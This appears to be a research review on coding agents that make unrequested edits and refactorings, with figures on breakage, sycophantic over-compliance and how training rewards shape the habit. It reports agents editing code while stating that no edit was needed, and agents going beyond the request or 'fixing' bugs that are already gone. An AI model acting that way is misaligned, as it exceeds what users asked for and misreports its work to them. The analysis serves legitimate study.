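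The software detected refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers'. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. The agents' most common refactoring was to give part of a long expression its own variable name, while developers more often split a piece of code off into a new method. Agents refactored in 14.7% of their patches with the OpenHands harness and 25.9% with SWE-agent.

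Not all of these refactorings were unrequested improvements. In about half of the agent patches that contained refactoring, the developer who solved the same issue had also refactored, which suggests that some of those issues called for it. In the other 393 patches, only the agent had refactored. Tian and colleagues had two models judge each refactoring, and one rated 46% unnecessary and the other 58%. People did not check those judgements on a large scale.

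Tian and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of failure differed between patches with and without refactoring when other measured features were held equal. Those features included the difficulty of the issue, the model, the harness, the size of the patch and its overlap with the developer's solution.

| Outcome | Odds ratio for patches with refactoring | p-value |
|---|---|---|
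| The program compiles | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| The patch solves the issue | 1.09 | 0.543 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so a ratio of 0.42 means the odds of compiling were 58% lower. For example, if half of the patches without refactoring compiled, about 30% of otherwise similar patches with refactoring would compile.

The second ratio is too close to 1 to distinguish from chance, but refactoring may still have affected whether the issue was solved. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.4, which is compatible with a modest harm or a moderate benefit. A program that doesn't compile can't solve anything, but the two results are consistent if most of the patches that failed to compile would not have solved the issue anyway.

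The type of refactoring mattered more than whether a patch included any. Patches that restructured methods had much lower odds of compiling (odds ratio 0.23) and of solving the issue (0.22). Patches that removed something, such as an unused parameter, did better than average on both, though there were only 114 of them.

While trying to fix an issue in the Jackson data library, one agent restructured an existing method by adding a parameter to it. The surrounding class had to provide that method in its original form, so the program no longer compiled. The agents that solved the issue instead added new methods next to the existing ones.

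A regression can't show that the refactoring caused the failures. An agent that has misunderstood a program may both restructure it needlessly and write code that doesn't compile, and the controls only partly account for this. The detection software can also misclassify a botched edit as a refactoring, and the regression then counts any resulting failure against refactoring. In one patch, an agent pasted a test class over the opening lines of a source file. The software recorded this as moving a class, and the program failed to compile.

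The study links tangled refactoring to visible breakage, but it doesn't measure how often such refactoring changes behaviour unnoticed. A compilation error is the least dangerous kind of fault, because the user finds out immediately. A patch counted as solving the issue if it passed the benchmark's tests, and those tests can miss silent changes like the one in the timeout example. The study's agents also used models from 2024 and 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made more basic errors than current ones do.

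### How people and refactoring tools compare

The models' failure rates are hard to interpret without a comparable rate for human developers. None of these studies ran its checks on a representative sample of developers' everyday refactorings. Wang and colleagues report that expert reference solutions passed all of their checks, but those were finished solutions rather than typical first attempts.

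Research on human refactoring mostly doesn't measure how often refactorings break working code. Tian and colleagues cite Bagheri and Hegedüs, who found that a large fraction of bug-introducing commits also contained refactoring. This suggests that people's refactorings often break code too, but it doesn't show what share do. Developers refactor so often that many bug-introducing commits would contain refactoring even if it were harmless. The breakage rates for models therefore don't show that agents are worse at refactoring than people.

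Automatic refactoring tools are the other natural baseline. Code editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and Eclipse can rename a method or extract a block of code by applying a fixed transformation, after checking conditions meant to make it safe. They sometimes break code too. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues collected 226 real bugs in the refactoring tools of three editors, reported between 2005 and 2024, for *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026). In 185 cases the refactored program did not compile, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently.

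One of these bugs resembles the shortened timeout line. A developer used IntelliJ IDEA to move an `if` statement into its own method. The original program read the first item of a list only if a condition held. The tool passed that item to the new method as an argument, so the program now read it whether or not the condition held, and crashed when the list was empty. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the initial report.

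Bug counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many millions of times people used these tools without trouble. There is one small direct comparison between language models and well-tested refactoring tools. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined 313 refactorings by GPT-4 and Gemini and found that 22 of them, or 7%, either changed what the code did or contained syntax errors. The researchers then identified which refactorings the models had attempted and applied the same ones to the original code with the well-tested tools, which avoided all 22 faults.

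For common refactorings within one file, established tools were safer than the language models of 2024. But the tools can't do everything an agent does. Shi and colleagues cite research in which existing tools did not support 61 of 100 known types of refactoring. Even where a tool exists, an agent usually edits the text directly, which bypasses the tool's safety checks.

### Requested and unrequested refactorings

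Nearly all of these rates come from refactorings that someone requested, and an unrequested one could be riskier or safer for several reasons.

Agents may be less careful when refactoring is not their main task. A request to refactor implies that behaviour must stay the same, and Dristi and Dwyer's prompts explicitly allowed the models to do nothing. An agent fixing a bug has no such reminder about the surrounding code, and any new test it writes will probably cover the fix rather than the refactoring.

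Faults are also harder to find in a mixed patch. Differential fuzzing works because a pure refactoring should produce no differences, whereas a bug fix is supposed to produce some. For the timeout patch, comparing the old and new programs would reveal two differences, one when a caller passes nothing and one when a caller passes 0. The user wanted only the first, but the comparison wouldn't show which one was intended. Similarly, a human reviewer who expects a new default may accept any change in how the function handles timeouts.

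In Goel and colleagues' study, 89% of the unneeded blocks of code affected behaviour. However, many of those blocks were added checks rather than refactorings, and a change in behaviour is not always a fault.

However, an agent that refactors on its own initiative can choose easy changes. Tian and colleagues found that agents mostly made small changes to single expressions. Benchmarks for requested refactoring tend to use harder tasks, and Shi and colleagues deliberately removed simple ones. A model told to refactor may also change code that was best left alone. Agents working on real projects can also read the surrounding files and run the tests, which the models in several of these studies could not do.

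A typical unrequested refactoring probably breaks code less often than the benchmark tasks do, because it is smaller. But when it does, the fault seems more likely to go undetected, because the tests aren't designed to catch it and the reviewer isn't looking for it. None of the studies measured this directly. A researcher could do so by separating the refactorings from agents' bug-fix patches, applying them alone to the original code and then fuzzing both versions.

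Until someone does, any estimate for a whole patch is only illustrative. In Tian and colleagues' study, agent patches with any refactoring contained about three refactorings on average. At Dristi and Dwyer's rate of 5.7% per refactoring, about 16% of such patches would contain a silent fault. At a rate of 1%, about 3% would. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the user values the tidier code.

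## Whose preference an unrequested change serves

When an agent tidies code for a user who doesn't value tidiness, it may be following its own taste, or it may have misunderstood the user, among other possible explanations. These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer request should solve the problem if the agent misunderstood, but may solve only part of it if the agent has a taste of its own.

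### What "preference" means here

A preference here means a stable tendency to choose one kind of result over another across different settings. A model that keeps shortening tests for `None` in many projects, whether or not the users like compact code, has a preference for brevity. It can have this preference whether or not it experiences anything or cares how the code turns out.

Some philosophers define desires partly in terms of behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses two such views. Dispositionalists would check whether a system tends to behave like a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they make rational sense of its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the interpretationist view to language models. If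 attributing beliefs and desires to a model explains its behaviour more easily than the details of its implementation do, interpretationists count that as evidence that the model has them.

The modest sense of preference requires less than either view, because a tendency to write short lines doesn't have to fit into a wider pattern of beliefs and goals. The claim that an agent has such a preference can still be false, since a tendency that disappears with a new user or project isn't a preference. A single edit isn't enough to establish one.

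### Four explanations of the same edit

In the timeout example, the agent may have written `timeout or 30` because it treats shorter code as better everywhere, or because it expected the code to impress this user. It may have taken the request as an invitation to modernise the function, or it may have written the line that way because programmers often do.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
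|---|---|---|
| The model carries a standard of quality with it | similar edits for different users and projects, including users who have shown no interest in them | edits that keep reversing direction or change with each user's taste |
| The model tries to please the user | more edits when the user seems to want them, fewer when the user would be happy with none | extra edits that continue after the user objects |
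| The model misreads what the user wants | no extra edits once the request is clear | edits that the model makes after correctly stating that none are needed |
| The model repeats habits from human code | extra edits of the kinds and in the amounts that developers make | edits that developers seldom make, or far more of them |

"Tries to please" is also meant modestly here. It means only that the edits depend on signs of what the user will approve of.

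Misreading clearly explains some cases. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs, and adding one sentence stopped this completely. Other excess is harder to remove. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by only about a third. Some models may have misread that instruction too, but it seems about as plain as it could be.

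Copying developers' habits would explain why agents leave about as much unneeded code as developers do, although Goel and colleagues found that most models left less on one benchmark. Copied habits alone don't easily explain why models of similar ability differ so much, unless their training data also differed greatly. They also don't fit well with the kinds of edits agents make. Tian and colleagues found that when refactoring during other work, developers mostly moved code into new methods, while agents mostly gave names to parts of expressions.

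The same edit can have more than one explanation. For example, a model may have learned a habit from human code and now apply it so widely that it works as a standard. The most useful experiments therefore remove one possible cause and keep the others.

### Ten requests to refactor clean code

*Your Wish Is My Commit* by Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, the study of repeated refactoring requests mentioned earlier, used 60 Java programs. Fifty were published solutions to standard algorithm problems, each 13 to 229 lines long, and ten were highly graded pieces of student coursework, each with roughly 16 to 34 files.

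The researchers ran three GPT models in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code. A language model played the user and asked each agent ten times to refactor each program. The simulated user could not say what to change, where, how or why. With 60 programs and five models, this produced 3,000 turns.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, or about 15%. After each turn, the researchers measured code quality with two analysis tools. Complexity and "code smells", which are surface signs of possible design problems, fell sharply after the first turn and then barely changed. Coupling, the degree to which classes depend on each other, kept rising. The programs were evidently not perfect to begin with, so the researchers considered one round of cleanup reasonable. They expected an agent with good judgment to stop by the second turn.

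They measured the volume of editing as churn, which compares the lines an agent changed with the length of the original program.

```
churn = (lines added + lines deleted + lines modified) / lines in the original program
```

Churn is the number of lines changed in all turns up to the first one without an edit, divided by the length of the program. If an agent changes 200 lines of a 50-line program in the first turn, 150 in the second and none in the third, its churn is 7. These are the averages for the algorithm programs.

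| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn up to that turn | Own additions later removed, per program | Edited while saying no edit was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 16.0% |

The researchers recorded a run that never stopped as stopping at turn 10. Churn was much lower on the coursework, between 0.47 and 0.88, mainly because those programs were longer. Even at 0.47, an agent changed at least 650 lines of a program that had already earned a top grade.

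Opus stopped editing the algorithm programs earliest, but it resumed when the requests continued and added churn of 6.7 after its first stop, the most of any model. This comparison is a little unfair to Opus, because a model that stops at turn 3 has seven more turns in which to resume editing, while one that never stops has none. Over all ten turns, Opus's churn was about 16, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.5 and 31 for GPT-5.4.

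When agents left the code alone, they usually explained why. They declined outright in 83% of these turns, as in "I won't make changes just because the request is ...". They asked for a concrete goal in 61% and described the code as already good enough in 47%. Many replies included more than one of these responses.

### Saying no and editing anyway

The study's most striking result is that, on the coursework programs, Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns where it indicated that no edit was needed, more than twice the rate of any other model. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence against misreading, because the agent had apparently understood that there was nothing left to do.

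The evidence for the exact figure is weaker than it looks. The researchers found these statements by searching the agents' reasoning and replies for certain phrases. The search flagged about 600 of the 3,000 turns, of which about 170 contained an edit and 430 did not. The researchers counted those 170 as false alarms when they assessed the search's accuracy, but the same turns are also their evidence that agents contradicted themselves. They do not report reading the turns to see which description was correct.

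Some of the statements may have been consistent with the edits. An agent could make one last useful change and then report that the code needs nothing further, or it could edit one class and leave another alone because it is already clean. The 71.7% is also an average over only ten programs, each run once.

The lower figures for the GPT models don't show that they were more consistent. GPT-5.4 never left an algorithm program unchanged before the last turn, so when it said that no edit was needed, it must almost always have made one anyway. Its average of 16% probably means that it never said this about most programs and that the researchers scored those programs as zero.

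Agents undoing their own work is firmer evidence because it is measured from the code rather than from phrases. In each algorithm program, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements. GPT-5.4-mini also restored 1.3 elements per program after deleting them, which the Claude models almost never did. An agent with a settled idea of good code would have little reason to reverse its own changes this way.

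### The direction of the edits

Because the user asked for every edit, the experiment is better at isolating compliance, meaning what an agent does when it has little reason to edit besides the request. But the user never said what the code should become, so the agents had to decide that themselves.

The agents nearly always chose more structure. Opus added an average of 42 elements to each algorithm program and deleted fewer than seven. The researchers also counted how often agents extracted code into a new method or class, and how often they did the reverse, called inlining.

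| Model | Extracted / inlined, algorithm programs | Extracted / inlined, coursework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4 / 0.1 | 7.2 / 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 / 0.5 | 3.5 / 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.3 / 1.2 | 14.5 / 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 / 0.3 | 22.6 / 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 27.5 / 0.5 |

The starting code explains part of this pattern, because a short program with few methods has more to split than to merge. Developers also often extract methods when they refactor. But as the agents kept splitting the code, they created more pieces that they could have merged, and they seldom merged them.

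The tendency also looks fairly stable. All five models extracted more than they inlined on both sets of programs, and the three GPT models extracted more than either Claude model on both. This meets the modest definition of a preference, at least for Java programs and vague requests. The difference between the GPT and Claude models is less certain, because the GPT models edited in more turns and so had more chances to extract.

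The researchers accounted for the number of turns when they measured how often agents returned to code they had already changed. On both sets of programs, the GPT models kept reworking the same places, while the Claude models spread their edits more widely. This difference in how the models work is stable, but neither approach is obviously better.

Together, the results suggest that the models tend towards more structure but lack a clear standard for when the code has enough of it. This tendency can explain which edits an agent makes when someone asks for more, but not why the agent keeps agreeing to make them.

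### How far sycophancy explains the editing

Jiang and colleagues attribute the continued editing to sycophancy. Earlier research found that chat assistants agree with users' stated views and give up correct answers when users push back. Coding agents are built on the same kind of model, so the researchers expect them to show the same weakness through unnecessary edits instead of agreeable sentences. An agent that declines to refactor and then gives in when asked again does look a lot like an assistant that abandons a correct answer.

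The two cases differ, though, because a user who asks ten times for more refactoring is giving good evidence of wanting it, while insisting that a wrong answer is right doesn't make it right. The agent might also infer that its earlier attempts missed something. It is then reasonable to read the request as asking for another attempt, even if a better agent would first ask what the user has in mind.

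The editing counts as sycophancy only if it also leaves the user worse off. The rising coupling and the extra code to review do harm the user, but the researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds, so the full extent of the harm is unknown.

The researchers' variations don't settle the matter. They ran GPT-5.5 on one program ten times at each of five levels of reasoning effort, and more reasoning led to more undoing and redoing. This suggests that the editing isn't just carelessness. Churn before the first stop also went up when the simulated user was an expert who gave concrete directions. Sycophancy could explain that, but so could ordinary obedience, since the user was asking for concrete changes. The agents also kept editing when they were given large open-source projects, so the behaviour isn't limited to small programs.

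Researchers could test for sycophancy directly by giving every agent the same code and the same wording, but telling half of them that an automatic scheduler sends the request every hour and that nobody reads the replies. If those agents edited as much as the others, a wish to please a person would be a poor explanation for the edits. Until someone runs this test, the study is good evidence that agents over-comply but weaker evidence of why they do.

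### Bug reports for bugs that are already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an insistent user. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each, and gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program code alone, though agents could still add tests or documentation. Five models changed the program code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases.

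The researchers then compared different instructions. The plain version contained only the bug report. In another, they told the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it. In a third, they added that if the bug was gone, the agent should report that and make no changes.

| Instruction | Left the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Left the code alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
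| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under the last two instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), so the improvement came from what it did with that knowledge. This suggests that misreading the code is not the only reason agents make edits. They may also have misread the assignment. An agent told to "fix the issue" could conclude that it has to submit some change, and the third instruction corrects that belief.

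Gloaguen and colleagues call the behaviour "task-level sycophancy", because the agent goes along with the bug report's premise that a bug exists. The term fits agents that never check whether the bug exists, but it fits less well when an agent finds no bug and edits anyway, because a user would presumably be just as pleased to hear that the bug is gone. In that case, the agent seems to be trying more to meet its own idea of a finished task than to please the user.

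The edits seem to have more than one cause. In 87% of the runs where Sonnet changed the code after receiving only the bug report, it made a fix for something other than the reported bug. Many of those fixes could be unrequested improvements. In 47% of those runs, it made an edit that didn't change what the code did, which is hard to explain as an attempt to make the code more robust. However, these labels were assigned by a model, which labeled edits as useless more often than human reviewers did.

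Agents do not edit indiscriminately. The researchers also prepared 150 tasks with an incorrect fix already in place, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited the code in 29% of these, slightly less often than when the bug was really gone. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks, but an agent with a general preference for editing would have edited the broken code too. Agents may decide partly by whether the code looks recently fixed.

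### Which quality a model chooses

Compliance can explain why an agent edits code, but a request to "improve this code" doesn't specify which qualities to improve. The refactoring system tested in *REFINE* (2026) reduced code smells with all three models it used, but it did not uniformly improve other measures, such as ease of testing and average method length. A model that tries to improve one quality may therefore sacrifice another that the user values more.

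In *Determining the capabilities of generative artificial intelligence tools to increase the efficiency*, Tkachuk (2025) gave the same code to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude. Most of their fixes were the same, but each tool also made changes of its own. In one example, two classes referred to each other in a way that leaked memory. All four tools fixed the leak, but Copilot and Gemini also changed the printed messages to make debugging easier, and Claude proposed new names for the functions. In another example, ChatGPT and Copilot replaced a slow sorting method with a faster one. Gemini suggested removing the sorting because the function did not need it, and renaming variables.

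Tkachuk asked for refactoring, so many of these extras were probably part of the request. Still, the four tools made different extra changes when given the same code and task. The study has only five tasks and uses models from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't show whether each tool would make the same changes again. For the leaking classes, "additional refactoring actions" was one of six things that raised a tool's score, so a tool that fixed only the fault would have scored lower.

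*Analyzing Developer-ChatGPT Conversations for Software Refactoring* (Chavan and colleagues, 2024) examined a larger collection of 447 conversations, with similar results. ChatGPT often made its own assumptions about which qualities to improve when the developer had not specified any, according to *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies of refactoring with language models.

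*How to Refactor this Code?* (2024) found that developers' requests were often generic and that ChatGPT typically supplied the aim. The aims it mentioned most often for the code's internal design were dependencies and inheritance, at about 25% each. Both concern how the parts of a program are arranged, which the agents in the ten-request experiment also kept changing. The similarity is only suggestive, because the models were different and a model's stated aim may not have produced the edit.

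This evidence fits a standard that the model falls back on when the user gives no guidance, but it also fits a guess about what most users like. These explanations differ in what the model does once a user gives guidance. A researcher could test this by sending the same small request on behalf of a user who likes short functions, a user who dislikes them and a user who says nothing about them. If the model splits functions for all three, it is applying its own standard. If it splits them for everyone except the user who dislikes short functions, it follows stated preferences and otherwise uses a default. In that case, describing the user's tastes in the project's instructions would help more than a general warning against unrequested changes.

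## Whether helpfulness training rewards unrequested improvements

One explanation for models' tendency to make unrequested improvements is that helpfulness training rewards such edits. Language models first learn to predict text. In helpfulness training, developers then reward them for outputs that people or other models judge useful, or for completing tasks. The argument for this explanation has four premises.

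1. People and models that grade answers favour fuller ones.
2. Reward models, which developers train on such grades, learn the same taste.
3. Training on coding tasks pays for passing tests and charges nothing for extra edits.
4. Habits that a model learns in these ways carry over to real work.

Premises 1 and 2 concern training on ratings, while premise 3 concerns training on tests. If premise 4 holds, either kind of training could produce the habit by itself, so the argument doesn't require all four premises.

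### How ratings become a reward

In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice.

```
P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
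```

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that 73% will pick answer A if it scores one point higher than the other. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for choosing an answer. If 73% pick the answer with an added safety check when everything else is equal, the check is worth one point, whether or not the user asked for it. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly.

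Ratings can reward the wrong things. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the gain in reward during preference training came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

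Models used as graders have similar faults. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, lists a bias towards verbosity as a known fault of models that judge open-ended answers, but describes the evidence on how well models judge code as mixed. Graders that give long chat answers higher scores may not do the same for extra code edits, because a long explanation only takes time to read, whereas an extra edit changes the program.

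### What graders of code prefer

The closest evidence on edits comes from *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 500 choices by developers in each of three settings. In one, a developer highlighted code, asked for a change and chose between two models' edits. A language model compared the edits in each pair on qualities such as clarity and robustness. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each quality influenced the developers and 13 automatic graders.

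When choosing between edits, developers gave more weight to clear, explicit code than the model judges did. Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers see an edit as a chance to improve the code, while model judges mainly check that it makes the requested change correctly and minimally. This supports the first premise for people but counts against it for models. In chats about code, by contrast, the model judges favoured longer explanations and people favoured shorter ones.

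The evidence is limited even for people. A developer may pick the clearer of two edits when both stay within the request, so a preference for clarity doesn't show a preference for unrequested changes.

Reviewers of security patches gave similar reasons for their choices in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026). They rated readability as the strongest influence, followed by added comments. The number of changed lines mattered less, and reviewers gave "less code" as a reason only five times. But the experiment used only eight patches, so it can't show how reviewers would react to a patch ten times larger than necessary.

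Other evidence shows that developers prefer smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. Excluding ties, the majority judged the repair with less excess to be easier to review about 95% of the time and more faithful 97% of the time. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system that uses a model judge to discard patches engineers would probably reject, and gives unwelcome stylistic changes as one reason for using it.

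These results are compatible because the graders answered different questions. Someone choosing between two finished edits to the timeout function may well prefer `timeout or 30` because it is neat and easy to read. They don't have to check whether any caller passes 0, or deal with the consequences if one does. A reviewer who is responsible for the program has more reason to prefer the edit that changes one number. The first premise therefore plausibly describes quick ratings of finished code, but not what developers want from a patch they have to maintain.

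### Whether reward models learn the preference

Mittal and colleagues also tested how well automatic graders predict developers' choices. Two of the 13 were reward models.

| Predictor | Code completions | Requested edits | Chats about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, a reward model | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, a reward model | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| Best model judge in each setting | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
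| Majority of other people | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The judges' figures leave out cases where a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The figures for people come from only 30 examples in each setting.

Neither reward model predicted which edit a developer would choose better than a coin toss, which would score 50%. If developers do prefer improved code, these two models hadn't learned that preference. A score near 50% doesn't rule out a bias towards larger edits, because a reward model that always chose the larger edit would also score about 50% if developers preferred the larger one half the time. A test for that bias would compare the reward model's scores for the same edit with and without an unneeded check.

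Both reward models are also small, and the companies behind the leading agents rarely publish theirs. Some developers use a general model as the grader instead. This could discourage extra edits if these graders favor minimal changes, but their verdicts aren't stable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that cues in the prompt changed model graders' decisions even when the code stayed the same.

The second premise is therefore well supported for length in chat, but there is little evidence for it on code edits.

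### When tests favour the broader patch

Models can be trained on coding tasks without raters. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and a program runs tests on every attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model can fix a bug with a minimal patch or with a broad one that also rewrites the surrounding code. The minimal patch passes the hidden tests 60% of the time. The broad patch passes 62% of the time, because the rewriting occasionally handles a case the model had not noticed. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

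| Patch | Average reward from tests alone | Average reward with a charge of 0.05 for excess edits |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Minimal | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The broad patch scores higher on tests alone, but a small penalty would reverse the ranking. The penalty would have to exceed 0.02 if it applied to every broad patch, or about 0.032 if it applied only to those that pass.

A difference of two points can have a large effect on what the model ends up doing. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The best possible strategy under such a penalty satisfies

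```
final odds = starting odds × e^(difference in average reward / β)
```

where the odds are those of writing a broad patch instead of a minimal one, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out writing each kind half the time and β is 0.01, tests alone multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up writing broad patches 88% of the time. With the charge, the odds shrink by a factor of about 20, and only 5% of its patches are broad.

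The result depends on the broad patch passing slightly more often. If both kinds of patch passed 60% of the time, tests alone would favour neither, and the model would keep whatever habit it already had. Premise 3 is therefore too weak as it stands. Extra edits that carry no penalty may persist through training, but training rewards them only if they make a pass more likely. They might do so when writing a function from scratch is easier for the model than finding the bug in the existing one. They might also make a pass less likely, since each extra change can break something.

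### Rewards that cover more than tests

Some developers reward more than passing tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's own coding model with a reward that depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. Cursor also writes that a strong agent must make the minimal necessary changes. The company tests for "eager editing" by checking how the model responds to questions where it should leave the code alone, though this test isn't necessarily part of the reward.

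Cursor also charges the model for effort.

```
charge = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))
```

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as *x* grows. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the added penalty is 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 once *x* reaches 99. The penalty for a needless rewrite is therefore largest on a small job such as the timeout change. But the penalty depends on effort, not on the number of changed lines, so it hardly affects an agent that writes `timeout or 30`, which takes very little effort.

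Rewarding quality can even encourage unrequested improvements. A grader might reward the shortened line for being succinct. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a study of training models on preferences about code, also treats concise, simple code as what people want. A grader who looks for good engineering may also give credit for added validation or a newly extracted function. Unless the grader separately checks whether the user asked for the change, grading for quality rewards unrequested improvements more directly than a test does.

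A reward can include that check. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a language model writes a list of criteria for each issue, which can include the functions the agent should change and the properties it should preserve. The training system then scores the agent's steps against the list. An edit to an unrelated function could lose points if the criteria are specific enough.

Training can also produce unintended clutter. During training, Cursor's model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor cites this as an example of the behaviour that led it to introduce additional rewards. An automatic reward had evidently failed to prevent the comments, though they weren't necessarily attempts to improve the code.

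Premise 3 is therefore false for at least one commercial agent, but it describes much published research. According to *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most existing methods of training models to repair code reward only correctness.

### Adding and removing a charge for edits

Ke and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether such training makes edits larger. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, to repair short programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The models generated 10,242 training examples in Python and 11,200 in Verilog by inserting bugs into correct programs. The researchers trained one version of each model with GRPO on correctness alone, and another on the same data with a penalty for larger edits.

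The penalty applied only to correct repairs, and only when the model was already solving the bug often enough. It was higher for a repair that was larger than the model's other correct repairs of the same bug. In the setting that produced the Python results for the larger model, a correct repair earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty of at most 0.05, the same amount as in the invented example.

The last column below gives the share of passing repairs that changed no more lines than the reference fix, calculated from the published figures.

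| Model and language | Training | Tests passed | Passing repairs no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | none | 86.3% | 70% |
| | tests only | 89.8% | 53% |
| | tests and charge | 91.2% | 90% |
| 7B, Verilog | none | 57.4% | 64% |
| | tests only | 68.4% | 12% |
| | tests and charge | 68.7% | 99% |
| 3B, Python | none | 53.8% | 63% |
| | tests only | 80.5% | 43% |
| | tests and charge | 79.1% | 86% |
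| 3B, Verilog | none | 45.9% | 74% |
| | tests only | 47.9% | 39% |
| | tests and charge | 52.6% | 71% |

Training on tests alone made all four models more accurate, but it also made them change more code than necessary. In one example, a function rounded numbers ending in .5 the wrong way, and the fix was to swap two calls. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the whole function, and its version still rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. The model trained with the penalty changed only the two lines.

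The habit carried over to a different language. When Ke and colleagues trained the larger model on Python with tests alone and then gave it Verilog problems, the share of economical repairs fell from 64% to 22%, and the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. This is good evidence for premise 4, at least for transfer between two kinds of short repair task.

The results differ somewhat from the toy case, where the broad patch had a small advantage in passing tests. In three of the four comparisons, the model trained with the penalty passed slightly more tests than the one trained without it, and in the fourth it passed slightly fewer. Small repairs could evidently work just as well. A plausible explanation is that rewriting was the easier way for these models to score early in training, and that rewarding only test results did little to teach them to find the bug. Ke and colleagues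 similarly conclude that the models learned to "hit" a correct solution through large changes.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the reward, using a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each and tested it on 400 others, including kinds of bugs it had not seen in training. A failed repair earned −0.2. A passing repair earned

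```
reward = 0.1 − excess
```

where the excess is measured against the smallest repair, as before. This is a much heavier charge than Ke and colleagues used. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 earned less than a failed one.

On the unfamiliar bugs, the model trained for correctness alone passed 73.5% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.189. The model trained with the penalty passed 78.2% with an average excess of 0.050. This comparison doesn't show whether the correctness reward made the edits larger, because it includes no figure for the model before training. In a separate run with one bug per program, the untrained model had an excess of 0.089 and the model trained with the penalty had 0.024, while both passed about 75%.

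Here too, the new habit carried over to another programming language. When Zhu and colleagues tested the Python-trained model on real bugs in Java projects, its excess was 0.060, down from 0.114 before training. It solved 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before training. The excess of a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, fell from 0.105 to 0.074, again with almost no change in the share of bugs it solved.

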